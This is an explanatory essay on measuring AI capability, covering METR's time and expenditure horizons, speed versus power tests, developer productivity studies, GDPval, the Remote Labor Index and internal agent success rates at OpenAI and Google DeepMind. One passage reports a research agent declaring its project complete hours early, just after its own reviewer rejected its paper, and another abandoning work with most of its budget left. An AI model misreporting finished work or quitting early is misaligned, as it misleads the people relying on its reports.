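METR's earlier task suite had few tasks at the lengths that mattered for the best models. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell in the range that determined these models' time horizons, so one or two more successes could raise a model's result considerably. In January 2026, METR tried to fix this by expanding the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although people had completed timed attempts at only 5 of those 31.

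The new suite changed the measured time horizons of the same models. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Both new values were near or within the old confidence intervals. But because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it concedes that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A time horizon therefore depends on the set of tasks used to measure it, as an average score does.

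The larger suite was adequate for about four months. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### The November 2026 update

METR next responded by adding much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that would take a person up to 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks, and estimates that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

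At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. The interval runs from about fivefold to fiftyfold. Even fivefold growth is faster than the original trend, so the acceleration that Lee doubted in April now looks real, at least for tasks like METR's.

Small differences in doubling time have large effects on forecasts. METR counts a working month as 167 hours. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes 3.4 doublings, which is about a year at the new rate and two years at the old one. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that systems would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Counting from the Mythos result in May 2026, the new rate would give a date around the middle of 2027, though METR called the starting value unreliable.

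It's also less clear what a horizon of months would mean. Kwa pointed out in January that all of METR's tasks were self-contained, whereas most projects that take someone months involve other people. A system with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works alone for three years. METR had no tasks that could distinguish these two cases.

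The November update also found two weaknesses that a single horizon does not show. One is that models did worse on costlier tasks. METR had seen signs of this in July, when it introduced an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the human is above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, in which six models tried to speed up a small language model's training, which volunteers had already made much faster. Human contributors had needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. The models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%. METR calls the cost of the human work very uncertain, and stronger models have appeared since.

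The other weakness is judgment, where models did worse without clear, fast feedback. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

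How difficult a task is for a model may also depend on feedback, which human completion time does not measure. Suppose two tasks would each take an expert 40 hours. One is to make a program run twice as fast, and the expert can time it after every change. The other is to choose a research direction for a team, and nobody will know for a year whether the choice was good. METR's scale gives both tasks the same length, but the November results suggest that current models are much more likely to succeed at the first.

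## How fast the AI itself completes a task

A task that METR rates at 40 hours takes a human expert 40 hours, but an AI agent might finish it in two hours or run for a week. The AI completion time depends on factors unrelated to the human time, such as chip speed and how long the model reasons before each step. People who ask for work usually care more about how soon they can use the result. If a contract would take a lawyer four hours to draft, but a model drafts it in three minutes and the lawyer spends two hours checking it, the human completion time is four hours and the AI completion time is three minutes. The client waits just over two hours.

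### Why a capability needs a time limit

Harding and Sharadin define a capability as reliable success under suitable conditions. If those conditions can include unlimited time, a very simple program has almost every capability whose results a computer can check. Suppose the task is to prove a theorem that has a 1,000-bit proof in a formal language. The program is certain to succeed because it checks every 1,000-bit string until it finds a valid proof.

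In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) traces this point to a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. Gödel saw that such a search would settle any question about proofs of limited length, and asked whether a much faster method existed. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings to try, or about 10³⁰¹. A computer that checked a billion billion strings every second would need about 10²⁸³ seconds, but the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

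In 1973, Leonid Levin published a cleverer method called universal search. It runs all possible programs side by side, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit in its length, and checks every answer they produce. If some l-bit program can find a solution in t seconds, universal search will find one within roughly 2ˡ × t seconds, plus the time for checking. For a 20-bit program that needs one second, this limit is about 12 days, before checking.

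Universal search is as fast as any other method up to a factor of 2ˡ, which depends only on the program and not on the size of the problem. But useful programs are much longer than 20 bits, and for a program of 1,000 bits the factor is about 10³⁰¹. An old laptop running universal search would eventually solve any checkable problem that GPT-6 Astra can solve. The only reason to deny that the laptop has Astra's abilities is that it would take too long to produce the answers.

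Resources other than time also need limits. In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table, an idea the philosopher Ned Block later made famous. The table lists a sensible reply for every way the conversation could have gone so far. A deadline would not rule the machine out if it could find the right entry quickly. Block used it to argue that intelligent behaviour doesn't prove that a system is intelligent, since this one only looks things up.

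Block's machine would be too big to build. Aaronson assumes, generously, that two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A table of all such conversations would need around 2 to the power 10²⁰ entries, far too many to fit in the observable universe. But the table is finite, so a computer that stored it could pass any conversational test that a person can pass. Aaronson uses this against the mathematician Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can do things no computer can. Anyone who thinks that computers will never pass such a test has to argue that they would need too much time or memory, or too long a program.

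Some philosophers answer Block similarly, arguing that a program small enough to exist has no room for a list of replies, so it would have to represent concepts and reason about them to hold the same conversations. Aaronson finds this interesting but declines to say whether such a program would be conscious. He also mentions the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program might exist but take astronomically long to find. In AI, this corresponds to the difference between the time a trained model needs for a task and the time its developers need to train it.

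Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure counts an agent's actions and rewards but not the time it takes to act. An agent that thought for a century before each move would score as well as one that made the same moves immediately. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime intelligence test" in 2010 to correct this. The agent interacts with a series of small environments, each for a limited period of clock time. The periods start very short and get longer, so the test suits both fast and slow agents. The environments get harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly. An examiner can stop the test at any time and get a score, which is more reliable the longer the test has run.

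Hernández-Orallo and Dowe balance the environments so that random actions earn nothing on average, which prevents a fast agent from scoring well just by acting often. They also measure an environment's complexity with Levin's formula, which adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. An environment with a short description therefore doesn't count as simple if it takes very long to compute.

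The time limit should depend on what the system is used for. A robot that catches falling cups has less than a second, while a system that designs drugs may have years.

### Speed tests and power tests

Psychologists distinguish speed tests from power tests. In a speed test, such as crossing out every letter "e" on a page in one minute, the questions are so easy that everyone would eventually get them right, and the score depends on how many a person finishes. In a power test, the questions get harder and time is plentiful, so the score depends on how hard the questions a person can answer are. Most school exams combine the two.

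Whether a test has a time limit can change which system ranks higher. Suppose system K answers 20 questions an hour and gets 90% right, while system L answers 60 an hour and gets 50% right. In one hour on a test too long for either to finish, K gets 18 correct answers and L gets 30. On a 20-question test with no time limit, K still gets 18, but L gets only 10.

Despite its name, METR's time horizon is closer to a power test, because it uses human hours to rate difficulty and doesn't score how fast the agent works. One limitation METR (2026) lists is that the method doesn't fully specify how much computing or calendar time an agent may use. This matters a lot if the agent would still be making progress after costing as much as a person, but little if it gets stuck early.

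Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of the ten abilities in their definition of AGI because they took their list from a psychological theory that includes it. Psychologists treat speed as a separate ability because people who are quick at one simple task, such as comparing two strings of digits, tend to be quick at others. Speed is also part of what an ordinary adult can do. Someone who needed an hour to read a sentence would be badly impaired, even if they understood it.

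The case for including speed in an intelligence score is weaker for machines. A developer can move a model to faster chips, and it will give the same answers sooner. Speed therefore depends on both the model and its hardware. If evaluators include it in the score, a new data centre could raise a model's measured intelligence. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting speed separately, along with the hardware and the cost.

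### How the time budget changes the ranking

Whether AI agents or human experts did better on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems that METR later included in its time-horizon suite, depended on how much time they had. In 2024, METR gave agents and experts the same total time on each problem. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours, divided into several attempts of which the best counted, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents.

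METR explains the pattern with a model of apple picking. The agent quickly picks all the apples it can reach, while people are slower but can climb to the higher branches. This would also explain why an agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget doesn't achieve twice as much with $2,000, since it has already picked the apples it can reach. In *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), Tom Cunningham of METR similarly observes that agents can mostly either do a whole task more cheaply than people or not do it at all.

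The same compute budget can also produce different results depending on how it is divided. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents optimise the software that AI systems run on, compares one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs using the same total GPU-hours. It tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on six tasks each. The long run won nine of the twelve comparisons, including all four on complete systems, where an agent presumably benefits more from what it learned earlier in the run. On the smallest pieces of software, the best of four short runs did about as well as the long one. Astra did better with long runs on every task, but Opus 5.5 did better with short ones on three. An evaluator who allowed only short runs would therefore underestimate Astra more than Opus 5.5.

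An agent may also leave some of its time unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two long research projects in which the agents could check their remaining time and money at any moment. Both spent less than half of their budget for running the model. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again. Another tried six approaches, ruled them all out within 14 hours, and never changed its approach after that, although 110 hours remained. The study attributes this to agents learning from human writing, which leads them to misjudge how much they can do in an hour. METR has the same problem and designs its harness to nudge agents to continue. A 100-hour budget is therefore only an upper limit on the effort behind a score.

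### Comparing spending instead of hours

An hour of an AI agent's time has no fixed meaning, because the agent may have one chip or a thousand. METR's expenditure horizon avoids this problem by comparing what an agent and a human achieve for the same money. In the first test, on speeding up a language model's training, each agent had 32 GPUs and could run for five days. The experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, which a comparison of hours would have ignored.

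METR estimates that each 1% gain takes $2,500 of human work, so a person with the full $10,000 budget should achieve 4%, well above the 1.5% that Claude Opus 4.8 reached. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent progress disappeared when METR remeasured their solutions.

The agents' horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs, as METR shows by varying it.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
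|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $2,500 estimate of the human cost may well be too low. It comes partly from two prolific contributors, who remembered spending an average of 24 hours on each of six improvements. One of them also reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking about and discussing ideas, which METR left out. Including that time would add 28 hours to each of that person's 18 improvements and more than double the human cost, making the agents' horizons considerably higher. However, the project's maintainer would accept only about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5, which suggests the horizons should be lower.

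The comparison with people makes sense only while agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR expects this to stop being true eventually, and then the two curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined. Newer models may be close to that point on some tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments on eight AI research problems. Models and human experts only proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Each participant had up to 40 hours on one GPU. The paper compared every model with the best human attempt at each problem.

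The experts needed 2.3 times as much GPU time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much. The problems all had quick, clear feedback, which suits current models.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found that progress can look very different when measured by speed rather than quality. Since December 2025, the ratio for leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Diminishing returns could explain the difference. If an expert makes most of their progress in the first 10 hours and very little in the next 30, a slightly better model will pass the expert's final score many hours earlier.

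Rising costs could also make the growth of time horizons misleading. Ord points out that if the cost of running agents grows faster than the length of the tasks they can do, part of the trend comes from higher spending, and the agents are becoming less competitive with people. But Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share has not risen as the models improved. If that is right, running the AI is a small part of the cost of using it, and the human work around it matters much more.

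### The time until a person can use the result

Suppose a task takes a person four hours, or 240 minutes. An AI system spends 20 minutes on it, and the person then needs 30 minutes to check the result. Half of the attempts fail, and the person redoes those by hand. The expected time is:

20 + 30 + 0.5 × 240 = 170 minutes

This saves 70 minutes, or 29%, although the AI is twelve times as fast as the person. If checking takes two hours instead of 30 minutes, the expected time is 20 + 120 + 120 = 260 minutes, and the person would finish sooner on average without the AI.

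In general, using the AI saves time if the AI's time plus the checking time is less than the success rate times the human time. Here that limit is 0.5 × 240 = 120 minutes. Making the AI instantaneous would reduce the expected time from 170 minutes to 150, while raising its success rate to 80% would reduce it to 98.

The person could also let the AI try again before taking over. If the second attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the expected time would fall to 135 minutes. But if the AI always failed again on tasks it had failed once, the expected time would rise to 195 minutes. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always completed some tasks of similar length and never completed some others, which suggests that the expected time is usually between these two figures.

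The calculation assumes that the person waits for the AI and that the check catches every failure. Someone who does other work during the 20 minutes spends only 150 minutes of their own time on average, but the result still takes 170 minutes to arrive. They could also run many agents at once, but at 30 minutes per check they can check only 16 results in an eight-hour day, however many agents they run and however fast the agents are.

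The same limit applies to whole jobs. If an AI instantly does the work that used to take 80% of the hours, the other 20% still takes as long as before, so the job gets done at most five times as fast (1 / 0.2). If the AI does 50% of the work, the limit is 2, and at 95% it is 20. Kwa (2026) applies this reasoning to Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half their time, and each line still needed as much thought, planning and discussion as before, their code output could at most have doubled. So the staff must now be doing less of this other work per line, or writing code that needs less of it.

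Kwa uses a standard economic formula in which more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. If coding originally took up half of the working hours, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa's guess is 2.5 times, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and people may use it for programs they barely need. The analysis is Kwa's personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

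### Measured effects on programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers. It found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and decided at random for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%.

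In screen recordings, developers spent only about 4% of their time waiting for the AI, so its own speed was not the main problem. They spent 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output, and accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, which left less time for the AI to save. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising the result to other kinds of software work.

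METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with better AI tools and 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten who had taken part before (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

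METR has also estimated the speedup from AI without running an experiment. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken an engineer without AI. The estimates imply that AI made the tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, depending on the person. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the true gain, because people give AI the tasks it is good at, including some they would never have bothered to do by hand.

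Studies of output avoid the problem of timing tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered them to double their output with AI within a year. It measured their output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. By the tenth month, the average developer's output had risen from 21 pull requests a month to 44. After comparing developers with one another within the same month, He and colleagues attribute a smaller gain of about 1.5 times to AI itself. The gain was much greater in newer code than in old code, which fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in mature projects.

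The work then piled up in code review. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, or about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other changes of similar size. The company kept up mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence that quality did not fall, but He and colleagues could not measure hidden defects or whether the code had become harder to maintain.

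*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the gain remains when software reaches its users. It compares more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with similar developers one year earlier. The figures below are for developers who had adopted automatic code completion, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work independently.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
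|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

A company could accurately report almost any of these numbers as its gain from AI. Releases are the closest to what customers care about, but even they may overstate the benefit. More new apps have appeared in several large app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that extra code is a very poor substitute for this work. The developers they studied chose when to adopt AI, so the numbers are less certain than an experiment's would be. However, He and colleagues found the same pattern at the company they studied.

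### Milestones defined by speed

Some definitions of AI capability include speed explicitly. *GPTs are GPTs*, the 2023 GPT-4 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, found that most US workers have jobs with some exposure to language models. It counts a task as "exposed" if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it equally well. This refers to how long the task takes with a person involved, not how long the AI takes. The four-hour task in the earlier example would not count, because AI reduces its expected time by only 29%. If the AI succeeded 80% of the time, the saving would be 59%, and the task would count. A task can therefore be exposed and still need a lot of human work, or be unexposed even though the AI often completes it in minutes.

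One milestone in *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025, is a "superhuman coder", a system that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. A system that wrote code as well as the best engineer but no faster would not qualify. The milestone does not include deciding which experiments to run. If coding takes half of a researcher's hours and the rest of the work stays the same, coding 30 times as fast makes the researcher only about 1.9 times as productive.

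In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "speed superintelligence", which can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. For example, a computer simulation of a human brain that ran 10,000 times as fast as the original could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. On a power test, which has no time limit, it would score the same as the person whose brain it copied. With any realistic deadline, it would far outperform that person at purely mental work.

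A mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human would have a much smaller advantage in work that depends on the outside world. During a month-long experiment, it would have the equivalent of more than 800 years to think, but the results would not arrive any sooner. If a project consists half of thinking and half of waiting for experiments, this mind would finish it in about half the time, and a mind only 100 times as fast as a human would take almost exactly as long. The faster mind would gain more only if its extra thinking reduced the number of experiments it needed.

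## Test tasks compared with real work

Testers prefer tasks that a skilled newcomer can start from a written description and that software can score. Ordinary work contains few such tasks, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a system will be useful at work. METR acknowledged this when it introduced the time horizon. In a list of differences that Witkin quotes, METR said that none of its tasks involved other agents, few required using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalized mistakes. Lee adds that workplace tasks often depend on one another, that their goals may change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether they were done well.

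### How the differences affect a score

Most of these differences make real work harder for an AI agent, but some can make it easier, and context can do both. METR calls a task low-context if it requires no prior knowledge of a codebase. In a company, the reason a program rounds prices down may exist only in an old email or a colleague's memory, and an agent that doesn't know the reason may mistake the rounding for a bug and break the invoices by changing it. But an agent with access to the company's files can read far more of them in an hour than a new employee could.

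An agent succeeds less often when the goal is unclear and it has to guess what someone wants. In an office it can ask, but few benchmarks allow this. A person may also be more lenient than a scoring program. A manager who wants last month's sales by region will usually accept a correct table in the wrong file format, but a program that requires a particular format will reject it.

METR expects tasks to become harder when an agent has to coordinate or compete with others. For instance, a supplier may hide how late a delivery will be. But colleagues can notice an agent's mistake in time to fix it.

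Many test environments let an agent try something, see it fail and try again. Real work doesn't always allow this, because some actions, such as sending an email to every customer, can't be undone.

How easily a result can be judged affects a model's training as well as its testing. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, so any task that software can score can become training material. METR points out that a tester who wants such a task not to overestimate real performance must make it more realistic than the laboratories' own training tasks, which is hard. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is more difficult to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, so models get less practice at the work that benchmarks leave out.

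### Scoring the same work twice

The effect of scoring is the easiest of these to isolate, because a person and a program can judge the same piece of work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents attempted real programming tasks, and the projects' tests checked whether the code worked. METR then reviewed one randomly chosen attempt per task as a whole, to judge whether the project could merge the change (add it to the official code) without substantial extra work. Reviewers looked for five kinds of failure, including missing core functions and inadequate testing.

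The agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes. According to a LessWrong post on the study, *METR Research Update*, the usual problems were too few tests, bad formatting and poor general quality. METR had spent a few hours improving the agents' instructions, particularly on testing, so careless prompting is not an obvious explanation. However, the study covered only 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and used agents from early 2025. A commenter on the post sensibly advises against taking the absolute numbers too seriously.

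A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), later examined SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source software and automatic tests check the result. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and either accepted them or requested revisions. Their acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, according to daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, and they would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes had broken unrelated code.

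Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR used human-written changes as a baseline to measure how often they reject good work. If maintainers accepted 80% of the human-written changes and 40% of the agents' changes, for example, the agents' adjusted rate would be 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' rate was only about half of what the benchmark suggested.

This halving applies to agents' first submissions. Human contributors usually revise and resubmit when asked, and an agent could do the same, so it would probably resolve a larger share of problems eventually. But the maintainer would have to read the change more than once. METR also found signs that acceptance rates were improving more slowly than benchmark scores, but considers this result weaker.

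### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Outside programming, researchers have built benchmarks from paid work and had people judge the results. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals based its tasks on their own work, such as producing a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. At launch, the best model scored just under 50%, and OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 that December.

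The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of at least 25 hours and around $600 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare the agent's result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

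Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The July leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. These rates correspond to about 39, 20 and 15 of 240 projects. The difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance, but Fable 5's lead probably isn't. Some of the rise since October may come from the stronger harnesses that the Center for AI Safety used to test the newer models.

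A model can match professionals in most GDPval comparisons and still complete few of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, because those projects require more work at once. Suppose a project has five parts: a floor plan, a 3D model, two rendered images and a list of materials. If an agent does each part acceptably 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all five right in only 17% of projects (0.7⁵). The benchmarks also differ in content. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which suits language models, while the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of animation, audio and computer-aided design. GDPval selects occupations by their share of US wages, and the freelance market has a different mix of work.

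Neither percentage measures the share of jobs that AI could take over. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to accompany real usefulness. But they note that the tasks are well-defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do all the work of a digital profession. By the time the AI starts a task, someone has already talked to the client and written down what the client wants. The automation rate can also understate an agent's usefulness, because it gives no credit for an incomplete project that a freelancer could finish in an hour.

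### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe how agents perform on real assignments from their own staff. In OpenAI's September 2026 report, an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and tasks were grouped by the estimated time a human would need. OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome, which may have removed some of the work that is hardest to judge. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

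In November, OpenAI published the rates at which agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks estimated to take four to eight hours.

Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but only 35% when launching them and 25% when writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for creating environments for training and testing models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58%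 for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

This is jaggedness within a single occupation. The kinds of work may differ in length, so the rates don't show that an hour of monitoring is easier for an agent than an hour of coding. But one overall success rate would mislead a manager who wanted to know whether an agent could write inference code.

In September, OpenAI said that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the November success rate of 35% on tasks of less than a day, because an intern gets help and well-defined assignments, while the November figures count only what agents finished alone.

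Agents that fail more than half of their longer assignments can still be worth a lot to the people using them. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. By mid-October, more than two thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once. Someone running several agents can discard a failed attempt and use one that succeeded, provided the failure is easy to see. But TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need a lot of human correction.

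### Google DeepMind's figures

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, finds that AI has automated some parts of AI research and development, but that humans remain involved and the process as a whole has not sped up significantly. A Russian report on the document, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), says that AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. Yet staff delegated only 11.9% of proposed code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April, and humans had to edit the rest. Argon solved only about half of the tasks in an internal DeepMind test.

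DeepMind could therefore describe its programming as three-quarters automated if it counted code, or about one-eighth automated if it counted finished changes. The lower figure is closer to what a benchmark of autonomous agents is supposed to predict.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the two companies' data to argue that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools.

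Naam compares these horizons with an extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models that METR has tested, a five-point increase in the index has corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon, so a model's index value can be used to roughly predict its horizon. The prediction is about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal horizon, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its internal horizon. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply.

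OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. The table shows METR's logistic curve fitted to the two rates for each month. The fit treats the tasks as taking 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, the geometric midpoints of the two ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
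| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

October's 80% horizon matches Naam's, but partly by coincidence, because the table doesn't adjust for bad requests or tools. October's figure is also far below the two-hour minimum for these tasks, so it depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

The 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is not much slower than the 3.6 months METR estimated in November. The doubling time at 80% is about 19 months. Naam is right that progress at high reliability looks slow, but the gap with the benchmarks is much smaller at 50%.

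The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is about 16 hours at 50%, which is 7 times OpenAI's October value, and 4 hours at 80%, which is 15 times OpenAI's value. These ratios are only approximate because they compare different models, but both are well below 33 and neither involves extrapolating from an index.

### What explains the gap

The most important candidate explanation is who does the task. METR's human times are for newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in METR's comparison. If OpenAI's estimates are for employees who know its code, a task it labels as 16 minutes would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and nearly 5 hours. The 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold, and Google's 41-fold gap to between 2-fold and 8-fold. Naam accepts that experts may be up to ten times as fast but replies, correctly,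 that the gaps are much larger than that. A tenfold difference would still reduce them to about 3-fold and 4-fold.

The correction may not apply. OpenAI described the task lengths in September as the time "a human would take", without specifying what kind of human. If the classifier estimated the time for a competent outsider, the lengths are already comparable to METR's and the full gap remains.

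Errors in the estimated lengths are another possible explanation, and they distort the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose agents succeed on 95% of tasks that really take 15 minutes and on 50% of those that take two hours. If a quarter of the tasks labelled as 15 minutes actually take two hours, measured success on tasks with that label falls to 84%. Impossible requests have a similar effect. If 10% of requests were impossible at every length, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On a curve with October's slope, that would cut an 80% horizon of 16 minutes to about 6. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and Naam says that the uncertainty in it doesn't change the overall conclusions much.

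Stricter scoring works the same way, except that it reflects a real shortcoming. If reviewers rejected half of all working code regardless of task length, as the SWE-bench maintainers roughly did, no group of tasks could reach 80% success and the horizon would be zero. So part of the remaining gap may come from code that runs but isn't good enough to use. An employer would care about this part, and correcting the task lengths wouldn't remove it.

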